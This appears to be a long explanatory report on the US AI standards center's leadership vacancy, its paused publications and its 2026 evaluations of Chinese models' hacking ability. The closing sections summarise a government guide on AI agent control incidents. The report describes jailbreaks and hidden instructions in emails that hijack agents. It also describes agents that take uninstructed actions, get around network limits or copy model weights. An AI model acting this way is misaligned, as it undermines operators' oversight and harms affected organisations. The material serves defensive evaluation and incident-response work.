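The Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the missing reports to August, although Budd had raised the matter in June. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked the most direct questions. In a letter to Lutnick dated 13 August, Khanna (2026) asked specifically why Burns and Fall had left, why the page about the testing agreements had been removed and why model assessments had been blocked. He also asked how the department would deal with the risks of Chinese models while the center had no permanent director,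 and whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda.

Khanna wrote that the White House had ousted both directors. The reporting supports this for Burns, but the department said only that Fall was stepping down.

In his letter, Khanna also conflates two changes that probably have separate causes. He objected that the center no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although under the president's AI Action Plan it is supposed to publish them "as appropriate". In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did, and that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, has no such findings. The subject had therefore dropped out of the reports more than a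 month before the June instruction, and at about the time Fall arrived, so neither the pause nor the vacancy explains its absence.

The five senators sent the administration nine questions on 3 August, addressed to Lutnick, Cairncross and Kratsios, among others. In one, they asked which agencies and officials evaluate the risks of models and decide on restrictions, and what part the center plays. They did not ask about the halt in publication.

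Khanna wanted an answer by 1 September, and the senators wanted one within 30 days of receiving their letter. On 8 November, the Associated Press mentioned the questions from Congress but did not report any answer. The White House did not respond to the AP's own specific questions about the center.

### Whether the vacancy prolonged the pause

The pause could have ended in August if it was meant to last only until the government had set up its new testing system. The administration completed the voluntary framework that month, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But no one seems to have announced an end to the pause. The executive order directs the agencies to "maintain" the classified tests as well as develop them, so officials could argue that carrying out the order never ends.

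The White House also had not released the framework itself when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later refused to give key documents about it to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, even though the two sides had reached an agreement in September. Cairncross's office sent the refusal in a letter, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Secrecy about testing was thus a wider White House policy that did not depend on who ran the center.

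The vacancy is also unlikely to explain the pause, because the center published its reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025, when it apparently had no permanent director, and the pause began while it had one. Fall also seems to have had limited influence over the White House. Transformer reports that officials briefed him on the abilities of the Anthropic models that the government restricted in June, and that the center had tested at least one of them days earlier. It also reports that the center's evaluations had little effect on the decision to restrict them.

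A permanent director might still have ended the pause sooner, because someone with no other agency to run would have had more time to press for publication and answer Khanna's questions. Khanna treated the vacancy and the missing reports as parts of the same problem, but he offered no evidence that one had prolonged the other. No one has reported that Fall tried to have the pause lifted, or that Arvind Raman refused to try after him. Raman was in some ways better placed than Fall to get it lifted, because the executive order requires the lead agencies to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST and gives the center's director no role.

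## Arvind Raman as acting director since July 2026

Arvind Raman came to the government from Purdue University in Indiana, where he had been a professor of mechanical engineering since 2000 and was dean of engineering. His previous experience at NIST was a month early in his career, according to Zhang (2026) in *Senators Grill NIST Director Nominee*. President Trump chose him to lead NIST in October 2025, and the Senate confirmed him on 12 May 2026, MeriTalk reported. He took the oath on 30 June and became the center's acting director three weeks later, when Chris Fall resigned.

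Raman may have started work at NIST before he took the oath. NIST's *June 16 - 17, 2026 VCAT Agenda*, the program for a meeting of the agency's outside advisers, already lists him as director and as a speaker on the first afternoon. An early start would make it easier to believe the Commerce official who said in July that Raman had already spent several weeks reviewing candidates to replace Fall.

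### What he told the Senate

At his confirmation hearing on 5 March, Raman promised to carry out the president's AI Action Plan. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, thought NIST had drifted from objective science under President Biden, and gave its guidelines on managing AI risks as an example. Zhang reports that Cruz also asked Raman to commit to keeping "divisive left-wing ideology" out of the agency, "even under the guise of 'safety'", and Raman said he would.

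Raman was more specific about AI testing in his written answers to Democratic senators, which appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026). He wrote that the center and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory should keep testing models and develop the science of measuring AI. He wanted the center to evaluate both American and adversary systems, and said this work would give "stakeholders in government and the broader public" critical information about how AI systems perform. Three months later, administration officials told the center to pause its public reports. Raman didn't commit to publishing any particular assessment, but his answer is hard to reconcile with keeping all of them secret.

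Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that the center "currently has no permanent Director" and asked Raman to commit to making sure it got one. Her question is the clearest confirmation that the post was vacant in March 2026, before the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns. Raman made no commitment, writing that it was "premature to discuss specific personnel actions" before he had talked to the department and the secretary.

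This answer may not mean much, because nominees rarely promise appointments they don't control. Raman gave almost the same answer when two other senators asked about a permanent director for NIST's manufacturing program. But it suggests that he expected Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to be involved in choosing the director.

### Running NIST and the center together

The center is a very small part of what Raman runs. NIST's budget for 2026 is $1.8 billion, according to NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT or Committee) Minutes* (2026), the record of the advisers' meeting on 27 March. About $663 million of that is money that NIST only passes on to outside recipients chosen by Congress. The center's $10 million is less than 1% of the rest. It surely gets a larger share of Raman's time than of the budget, given how much attention AI gets in Washington, but it competes with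 a long list of other business.

The table shows some of what was waiting for NIST's next director in March. Some of it may have been settled before July.

| Business | Position in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor research | NIST had taken over a national research center after the Commerce Department canceled a $7.4 billion agreement with the nonprofit that ran it |
| Help for small manufacturers | Senators of both parties objected that NIST was withholding money Congress had approved; the program's 2026 budget is $175 million |
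| Broadband grants | 14 states and territories were waiting for NIST's approval of their plans |
| Foreign researchers | Press reports described a planned three-year limit on their stays, which could affect up to 500 people |
| Buildings | NIST had about 100 buildings, most of them over 50 years old, and a $1.7 billion maintenance backlog |
| Research reactor | NIST was preparing to restart it after a fuel accident in 2021 |

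The center got more work after Raman took over. The agencies setting up classified tests under the June executive order had to consult NIST's director, and their deadline was 12 days after Fall's resignation became public. At the end of September, the whole agency had to start switching to "Super Intelligence" in its documents.

Raman has an experienced deputy, Craig Burkhardt, who by March had led NIST as acting director for 14 months. Burkhardt told the advisers that he had concentrated on operations and would return to being deputy when Raman arrived, and the June agenda lists him as deputy. If he handles much of the agency's routine business, Raman has more time for the center than his two titles suggest.

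NIST has not said who manages the center day to day. The most likely person is Andrew Kane, who was its chief of staff in March. A chief of staff normally coordinates the teams and decides what needs the director's attention. Kane had presumably managed the center day to day before, since it had no permanent director in March either. It is unclear whether he is still chief of staff, or whether Raman has given anyone at the center authority to make decisions in his absence.

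The double role also removes a step from the chain of command, because Raman now reports to himself. This could speed up decisions, since a report or agreement that once needed two approvals inside NIST now needs one. But nobody of a director's rank is now responsible only for the center. In March, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked Raman how he would balance the center against the Information Technology Laboratory. Raman replied with a list of priorities for AI and did not address the balance. If the center and the laboratory now compete for money or staff, Raman has to argue for the center and also decide whether it gets what it asks for.

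A similar arrangement may have slowed NIST's manufacturing program. Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, wrote in her questions to Raman that the program and the office above it had lacked permanent leaders for nearly two years. The program's acting director reportedly held at least three jobs and spent two days a week at its offices. Duckworth blamed weak oversight for delays averaging 84 days in processing awards. The comparison is imperfect because NIST was also deliberately holding back the program's money, which would have caused delays under any director. The center also awards few grants, if any, so a distracted director would cause other problems, such as unanswered letters from Congress or negotiations with developers that nobody senior has time to finish.

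### Why no legal deadline applies

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 limits how long an acting official can fill posts that require nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate. The center's directorship is not one of these posts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, sets out the rules in its decision of 1 October 2026, *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act*.

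When such a post falls vacant, the "first assistant" to the post takes over automatically. The president can instead choose another Senate-confirmed official, or a senior employee who has been at the agency long enough. The acting official can generally serve for 210 days from the start of the vacancy. If the vacancy exists in the first 60 days after a new president's inauguration, the limit is 300 days. Time during which a nomination is before the Senate doesn't count toward the limit, and a new 210-day period begins if that nomination fails. Once the time runs out, the post must stay empty and only the head of the agency can carry out the post's duties.

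The Commerce Department fills the center's directorship itself, without Senate confirmation. Secretary Gina Raimondo said "we've selected these individuals" in the department's 2024 announcement of the first leadership team. Fall took over within about a week of being chosen, whereas Raman, whose NIST post does require Senate confirmation, waited almost seven months from nomination to confirmation. Congress has not written the center into law, though a bipartisan bill that Cantwell asked Raman about in March would do so. Raman can therefore remain acting director for as long as Lutnick and the White House want.

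The 300-day limit may have influenced the nomination of NIST's own director. Burkhardt became acting director around the time of Trump's inauguration in January 2025, so the limit would have run out in mid-November. MeriTalk reported Raman's nomination on 21 October, less than four weeks earlier. (Zhang dates the nomination to November, perhaps because the formal papers reached the Senate later.) The timing could be a coincidence, but the nomination let Burkhardt stay on legally until Raman arrived. The administration faces no comparable pressure to choose a director for the center.

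The limit is fairly weak even where it applies. The GAO's decision concerned the Institute of Education Sciences, the Education Department's research arm, whose director needs Senate confirmation. The GAO found that Matthew Soldner had been the institute's acting director in violation of the law since 19 November 2025. He was still in the post more than ten months after that date. The GAO reported the violation to the president, which made it public but did not end it.

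If the same law covered the center, Raman would still be within its 210-day limit, which would run from 20 July to mid-February 2027. As a Senate-confirmed official, he would also be eligible to serve if the president chose him. The lack of a deadline may still have made the search less urgent, because there is no date by which officials must either name someone or explain why they haven't.

### The search for a permanent director

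Axios reported on 20 July that the Commerce Department expected to fill the permanent post within a few weeks. The post was still vacant on 8 November, when the Associated Press wrote about the center, and on 6 December. No candidate's name has become public, and the department has not explained the delay.

The department can appoint a director much faster when it chooses someone it already employs. Before he became director, Fall was a senior adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce, according to Bennet. The minutes of the March meeting list him as attending for the department, so he may well have heard Kane present the center's work a month before he took charge of it. A similar insider could presumably have replaced him in August. The department has not found one, which suggests that it wants someone from outside, has no suitable insider left, or is in no hurry.

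Pay is probably one obstacle to an outside search. In March NIST's advisers discussed reactor operators who were leaving for much better-paid private jobs, and the pay gap is likely to be wider for people who can build or test frontier models. The center also requires US citizenship and, for most work, in-person attendance, which excludes part of an international field.

Experience at an AI company is the best preparation for the job, but it may also disqualify a candidate. Burns's removal showed the risk for someone from Anthropic, and anyone who has recently worked for a leading developer may own its shares or seem to favor it. Candidates from universities or research institutes have fewer such conflicts, but some will have written about AI safety in ways that Cruz and his colleagues might dislike.

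All of this was also true in July, when the department expected an announcement within weeks. Either that estimate was unrealistic or something changed afterward. The job itself changed, since by November the center's officials had reportedly been asked to report informally to a White House office. A serious candidate would want to know who their boss would be before accepting, and the department may also have preferred to settle that question first. In the meantime, Raman was available at no extra cost. The evidence for either explanation is thin, but both fit the delay better than pay or citizenship rules do.

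### Staff departures and hiring

The center's staff had reason to worry about their jobs long before July 2026. In February 2025, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, reports of coming layoffs led outside groups to warn that the government would lose expertise it badly needed. One critic quoted by Fortune (2025) qualified the warning with "if confirmed". The institute was vulnerable to layoffs because most of its employees were probationary, meaning they had been hired recently and had weaker protection against dismissal.

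The office apparently avoided the worst of this. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (March 2025) reported that it had "so far been spared", and credited objections from Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's technical skills. Lawfare nevertheless described reduced capacity at the institute, and found it unsurprising because the Biden administration had created the office to serve its own approach to AI. Any losses from that period came from the change of administration, well over a year before Raman took over.

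Much less is known about departures since July. The Associated Press wrote in November that the center "has experienced departures", but did not say how many staff below the director had left, who they were or when they went. The phrase could refer to departures in 2025, departures after Fall left, or both. Without staff counts from before and after 20 July, there is no way to tell whether the vacancy has driven anyone out.

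Slight evidence suggests that the center was still adding people shortly before Fall left. NIST's *Jodi Casabianca (Fed)* (2026), a staff page created on 16 June, introduces a research scientist on the Applied Systems team, though she may have joined some time before the page appeared.

By 30 September none of the center's six teams was hiring. The vacancy may be one reason, since a new director would normally want a say in senior appointments. Another may be that the federal financial year ends that day, when offices often have little money left for new posts. The date is a poor guide to when hiring stopped, because NIST may have changed little more than the center's name when it updated the careers page the day after the executive order on "Super Intelligence". The notices could be months older.

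In March, NIST officials told the advisers that the budget for the agency's own research had fallen by $13.25 million. They planned to avoid layoffs by not replacing everyone who left, cutting grants and contracts, and slowing hiring "in non-priority areas". AI is one of the agency's stated priorities, so the center should have been relatively safe from the hiring slowdown. But the center's budget was so small that a few salaries could have used up any spare money.

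Researchers still have one way to join the center, a research associateship program run through the National Academies. According to NIST, Applied Systems takes part in the program, which has application rounds in February and August. An associate could help study how people use AI at work, but would not replace a permanent specialist in cyberattacks or biology.

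## Model evaluations since the director left

The center has published two assessments of AI models since Chris Fall's resignation became public on 20 July 2026. It published one on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 23 July and one on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 17 September. Both models are Chinese, and both assessments are about hacking. The center also published two assessments in the same length of time before 20 July, so the vacancy has not visibly reduced its output, though the newer assessments are much narrower in scope.

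The Associated Press claimed too broadly on 8 November, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center had stopped publishing. The GLM-5.3 assessment was 52 days old at the time, and the center had gone longer than that between assessments four times since September 2025.

The same story's narrower claim, that the center had stopped releasing reports on "how safely certain AI systems were performing", is closer to the truth. The center's last broad study of a model's safeguards was the GLM-5.2 report of 17 July. It has since published nothing comparable on biology or on the hijacking of AI agents.

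The table compares the two newer assessments with the last one from Fall's time.

| Model | Model released | Assessment published | Days between | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 17 July | 31 | General abilities, hacking, agent security, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 23 July | 7 | Hacking, with a brief finding on safeguards |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August; weights about two weeks later | 17 September | 34 | Hacking |

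### Kimi K3

The center and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 together. They were in a hurry because Moonshot, which had released the model on 16 July, planned to publish its weights by 27 July. After that, anyone could download the model, and the release could not be reversed. The two institutes published their findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

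The assessment relies mainly on two tests. One is ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The milestones include crashing the program, which is a modest success, and "arbitrary code execution", the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. A model's score is the percentage of milestones it reaches across all 41 flaws.

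Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model (one whose weights are public) at hacking, scored 24%. Kimi K3 could often make progress toward an attack without finishing it. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The second test, "The Last Ones", is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to break into. It has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model starts with access to the network and can process up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write.

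| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts for the best two |

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gave it access and told it to attack. The result is weaker evidence about well-defended networks because the simulation had no human defenders or defensive software, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers made sure the attack could be completed.

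The two institutes called their results preliminary. They had run only a selection of tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. The center normally downloads open-weight models and runs them on its own cloud servers, but Kimi K3's weights were not yet public, so the testers presumably had to use a version hosted by someone else. They estimated the model's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, which made the estimate less certain than those for other models.

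They reported only one finding about Kimi K3's safeguards, that these did not stop the model from attempting attacks during the tests. They updated the page on 12 August, when the weights should already have been public, but it was still a preliminary assessment of the model's hacking ability.

This assessment is weak evidence of how the center works without a director. Moonshot released the model while Fall was still in charge, so the testing probably began under him. The British institute also has a much larger budget and uses cyber ranges in its own research, so it may have done much of the work.

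### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is a better test because its whole assessment took place under Arvind Raman. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company withheld the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The center published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 34 days after the announcement and about 20 days after the weights were due. It found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

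That ranking puts GLM-5.3 ahead of Kimi K3, assuming that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights as planned, but it does not show that GLM-5.3 is close to the best American models. GLM-5.2 was also probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out in June, but its ExploitBench score was little more than a third of that of Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, went further and judged that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in the spring and given it only to selected organizations, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic believed that by September such a model was available to everyone.

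They also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time in simulated attacks, but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, which also supports its decision to restrict Mythos Preview. Still, the direction of the result is plausible, since the center had found similar weaknesses in GLM-5.2's safeguards.

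The exact percentages matter less for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain or alter the model to stop refusing. Good safeguards on an open-weight model mostly deter people who lack the skill or the computers to do that. The center assessed how capable the model is without safeguards, which is more useful for the government to know.

Test settings also affect such results. GLM-5.3 has three levels of reasoning effort, and its model card, *GLM-5.3*, recommends the highest, which is the default, for reproducing benchmark scores. A tester who chose a lower level to save money would probably underestimate the model. The center tested GLM-5.2 with the developer's recommended settings and maximum reasoning effort.

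### The broader report on GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much the center covered in an evaluation just before Fall left. The 21-page report on GLM-5.3's predecessor includes error ranges, descriptions of the benchmarks, an appendix on how the center ran the model, and some notes on Z.ai's finances.

The table gives some of its results for GLM-5.2 and three American models. All scores are percentages.

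| Benchmark | What a model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into working attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve difficult security puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real faults in public software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
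| FrontierScience | Answer science olympiad questions | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve advanced high school mathematics problems | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

All four models score near the top on mathematics and GPQA-Diamond, so these tests hardly distinguish them. The gaps are widest in hacking and on PortBench, whose tasks the center keeps private. Overall, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released about six months earlier, in December 2025.

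Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between those of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the center found that it performed well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. A report on hacking alone would not have included this result, which is useful to companies choosing a model for ordinary programming.

For the same report, the center tested whether AI agents would follow malicious instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents in a simulated office. It picked the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and situation, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. The center then used its automated system to search for new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these better than other open-weight models did, but not as well as the American models.

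The results on safeguards were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests the center sent it, even when the testers used known jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, in which it had to develop an exploit without any stated criminal purpose. On sensitive biology questions, the center checked how often and in how much detail GLM-5.2 answered, but not whether its answers were correct, so the result does not show how useful they would be to someone making a weapon.

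Like the center, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. On UK AISI's longer cyber ranges, the model was only similar to the older Opus 4.5. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The center's method for testing hacking ability seems to have changed little between its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Both used ExploitBench and combined results with the item response method the center had used for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the scores are not perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in its own assessment and 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment a week later. That difference is larger than the stated error for the first figure, so it probably reflects some change in how the testers ran or combined the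 tests. It is still much smaller than the gap to the American models.

The time from release to report also changed little between the two GLM models, from 31 days for GLM-5.2 to 34 for GLM-5.3. The center finished assessing GLM-5.2 after 22 days and published the report nine days later. The report's cover is dated 8 July, but the text gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it on the day it came out. If GLM-5.3's time is counted from the publication of the weights, the center was faster under Raman, taking about 20 days, but that assessment was narrower and should have taken less time.

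### Tests of American models

NIST's list of the center's updates has no report on an American model dated after 20 July. The list normally had none before the vacancy either, so their absence is weak evidence that testing stopped.

The Kimi K3 assessment offers some indirect evidence of continued access. The American models in it ran without their "system-level" safeguards, which are protections around a model, such as a separate program that blocks dangerous requests. The versions sold to the public have these safeguards on, and testers would normally need a developer's help to switch them off. So American companies had probably given at least one of the two institutes special access for these results, which appeared three days after Fall's resignation became public.

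The testers may have collected those results weeks earlier, though, because the GLM-5.2 report had already used Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the same way. These tests also differ from pre-deployment evaluations because the models were already in use, although only selected organizations were using Mythos Preview.

According to the GLM-5.2 report, the center switched off the American models' outer protections but left in place their training to refuse dangerous requests. The report's scores may therefore slightly understate what these models could do if someone removed that training too. A pre-deployment evaluation could go further, because the agreements allow for models with all their safeguards removed.

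NIST has not said which unreleased American models the center has tested since 20 July, what it looked for or whether a developer changed anything as a result. The center's total of more than 40 completed evaluations dates from May. An updated total could show whether the pace had changed without revealing anything about a particular model.

Developers could also disclose the center's tests. They usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, risks and testing. A system card can show that the center tested a model, but system cards are a poor measure of the center's overall activity. A developer might leave out a test because the center asked for confidentiality, the test found nothing notable or the findings were embarrassing.

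Pre-deployment testing has probably continued, since the agreements with developers did not depend on Fall and the White House had become more interested in such tests over the summer. But it may have slowed during the autumn. For example, companies could have begun sending models mainly to the agencies running the new classified process, and the public would not necessarily know.

The reports on Chinese models have therefore become an important source of information about American ones. The GLM-5.2 report let readers compare Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on the same tests, with their outer safeguards off. Neither company was the clear winner, as Mythos Preview led on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 led on CTF-Archive. When the center publishes less about Chinese models, the public also gets fewer of these comparisons.

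### NIST's evaluation platform

A week after Fall's resignation became public, NIST introduced a platform, the AI Technology Evaluation. According to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, it provides data unavailable elsewhere for grading how well models perform in selected areas. Such data makes a test harder to game, as the private tasks in PortBench do.

The platform probably belongs to another part of NIST, most likely the Information Technology Laboratory. This is inferred from the center's list of updates, which does not mention the platform but includes much smaller items, such as a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined. The center may still have helped design the platform or may use its data.

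The platform does not count as one of the center's model assessments, whichever office runs it, because it is a tool for testing models and its launch included no findings on a named model. The launch does show that NIST was still starting new AI testing work after its director had taken on a second job. But NIST had presumably planned the platform for some time, since Raman had been in office for less than a month.

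### Output before and after 20 July

The 139 days from 20 July to 6 December can be compared with the 139 days before 20 July, which include all of Fall's tenure. That earlier period began on 3 March, when the center apparently had no permanent director. How the two periods compare depends on what one counts.

| What is counted | Before 20 July | After 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments published within 139 days | 2 | 2 |
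| Assessments published within 82 days, roughly Fall's tenure | 2 | 2 |
| Assessments by when testing probably began, within 139 days | 3 | 1 |
| Published assessments that cover more than hacking and related safeguards, within 139 days | 2 | 0 |

The first two rows suggest no decline. The third moves Kimi K3 to the earlier period, because the center probably began testing it before the resignation became public. That leaves GLM-5.3 as the only published assessment that the center clearly started and finished under Raman. With numbers this small, moving one report turns equal counts into a large drop, so the counts can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

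The center has also published no assessment since 17 September, a gap of 80 days by 6 December. That is longer than most of its earlier gaps but well short of the longest, 140 days. A rough calculation gives a sense of how unusual it is. From September 2025 to September 2026, the center published an assessment every 70 days on average. If the reports came at random at that rate, the chance of none in a given 80-day period would be

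e^(−80/70) ≈ 0.32,

or about one in three. The reports don't really come at random, because they follow the release of important Chinese models, but a gap of this length clearly needs no special explanation. If the center published nothing until March, that would be harder to dismiss.

The release dates of Chinese models probably explain much of the timing of the center's reports. Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 a month after that, so the center had three strong models to assess in one summer. It could not have published those reports earlier under any director, and fewer releases in autumn would have given it less to assess.

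The narrower scope is the most noticeable change, but it has likely causes besides the director's departure. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited what the center could test in a week. Z.ai had drawn attention to GLM-5.3's hacking ability, so that was the natural subject for a quick report. The June executive order made hacking the government's main concern in testing new models, and the center may have put its few staff on that work. The June order to pause public reports could also have narrowed the scope if officials were more willing to approve findings about Chinese hacking tools than about biology.

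The lack of a permanent director may have contributed. A broad report needs several teams to finish their work at about the same time, and someone has to decide the breadth is worth the delay. But the wide-ranging DeepSeek report of September 2025 apparently came out during a vacancy too.

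## Guidance published under the acting director

After its GLM-5.3 assessment of 17 September 2026, the center published guidance instead of findings on models. On 16 October it released advice, written with two security agencies, on AI agents that act outside their instructions. On 24 November it released a draft on how to measure uplift. The June order to pause public reports on models probably did not apply to either document, because guidance deals with method and gives no results for a named model.

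### What counts as a control incident

The center, the NSA's AI security center and CISA jointly wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), a voluntary guide mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to gHale's (2026) summary for the trade site ISSSource, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, the guide matters most for unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The center tests such models, so the advice also applies to its own work.

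The guide covers "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and these actions breach its operator's explicit or implied limits on the task or weaken human oversight. An incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the organization. A near-miss is an event that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

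An action directed by an attacker does not count as "uninstructed," so the definition excludes agent hijacking, which the center's Agent Security team studies. The agencies also distinguish control incidents, which an AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its information. One event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being instructed to.

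The table applies the definitions to some invented cases.

| Case | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| An agent asked to speed up a program emails an outside company for help, against its operator's rules | Control incident |
| An agent in a test finds a way around its network limits, and a monitor stops it before it can use it | Near-miss |
| A planted message makes an agent send private files to an attacker | Cybersecurity incident, but not a control incident |
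| An agent makes an unauthorized payment while doing its task | Control incident, though not necessarily a cybersecurity one |
| An agent makes an ordinary mistake in work it was allowed to do | Neither |

Under the definition, the organization whose agent misbehaved decides whether the action was "significant" and what limits the organization had implied, and it may prefer to find that nothing reportable happened. The agencies leave a fuller treatment of scoring to future work and advise each organization to set its own severity scores. For now, two companies could classify the same event differently, so their incident counts could not be compared.

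The announcement by NSA (2026) adds to the confusion by describing control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, while the guide also covers actions that never affect an outsider. A company that relied on the announcement might ignore an agent that got past its controls inside a sealed test, where a developer would most like to discover the problem.

### What developers should prepare

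The guide has ten practices in five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; readiness of staff and organization |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; testing and protecting the monitors |
| Respond | Collecting and analyzing evidence; limiting the activity and shutting it down |
| Recover | Checking and strengthening containment before agents resume work |
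| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying the government; informing the public |

Most of the preparation is ordinary computer security, and the agencies tie many items to NIST's cybersecurity framework. An agent should have access only to the data and tools its task requires. Its network connections should pass through a monitored gateway and, where possible, reach only approved addresses. Where they can, developers should also run agents on single-use infrastructure, which makes it harder for an agent to leave anything behind for a later run.

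Other items are more specific to AI. The agencies advise developers to state the task and its limits clearly in the agent's instructions, and to restrict communication between agents so that they can't coordinate in unintended ways. They say developers should pay particular attention to any way an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model without monitoring. Developers should also be able to stop an agent quickly and have a system that automatically enforces the responses they have planned in advance.

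The same instructions can lead an AI agent to take different actions on different runs, so a control that worked once may later fail even though it has not changed. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to assume that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They also advise having both people and AI systems attack the controls before developers rely on them, but using AI systems for this only where a stray action could not harm critical systems.

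The agencies also recommend organizational measures, including drills, partnerships with independent auditors and evaluators, and a channel for outsiders to report incidents. That channel could be very important if an agent's activity reaches another company before the agent's operator notices.

None of the guide's advice is binding, including the advice to notify the government. A developer could follow the technical advice, which also protects the developer's own systems, and skip the reporting.

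### Where the incident guide came from

The agencies have not publicly tied the guide to any one event. Its introduction refers to "these incidents" without naming a company, a model or a date. The NSA's announcement is equally general, listing unauthorized network activity, the removal of sensitive data and break-ins to computer systems as possible harms. The agencies' warning about agents finding flaws uses the word "frequently", which suggests that they were drawing on experience, though it could also refer to what testers see in deliberate hacking exercises.

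AI incident response was on the center's agenda well before the autumn. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, the president asked NIST, including the center, to work with industry to include AI in incident response standards and plans. NIST held a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026. M S Raunak of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and Peter Cihon of the center quoted the president's request in the slides they presented there, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026).

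More than 400 people took part in the workshop, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a 2 November bulletin announcing the workshop report. The workshop covered much more than the October guide, including attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction. The center was therefore working on AI incidents two months before Chris Fall left, but the workshop is not evidence that anyone had begun writing the guide.

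The bulletin also lists, as possible future work, new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. The center had published a guide for that purpose 17 days earlier. The text of the workshop report may have been complete before October, or NIST may plan something further. The overlap could also be a small sign that the center and the rest of NIST were not coordinating closely.

### Reactions to the incident guide

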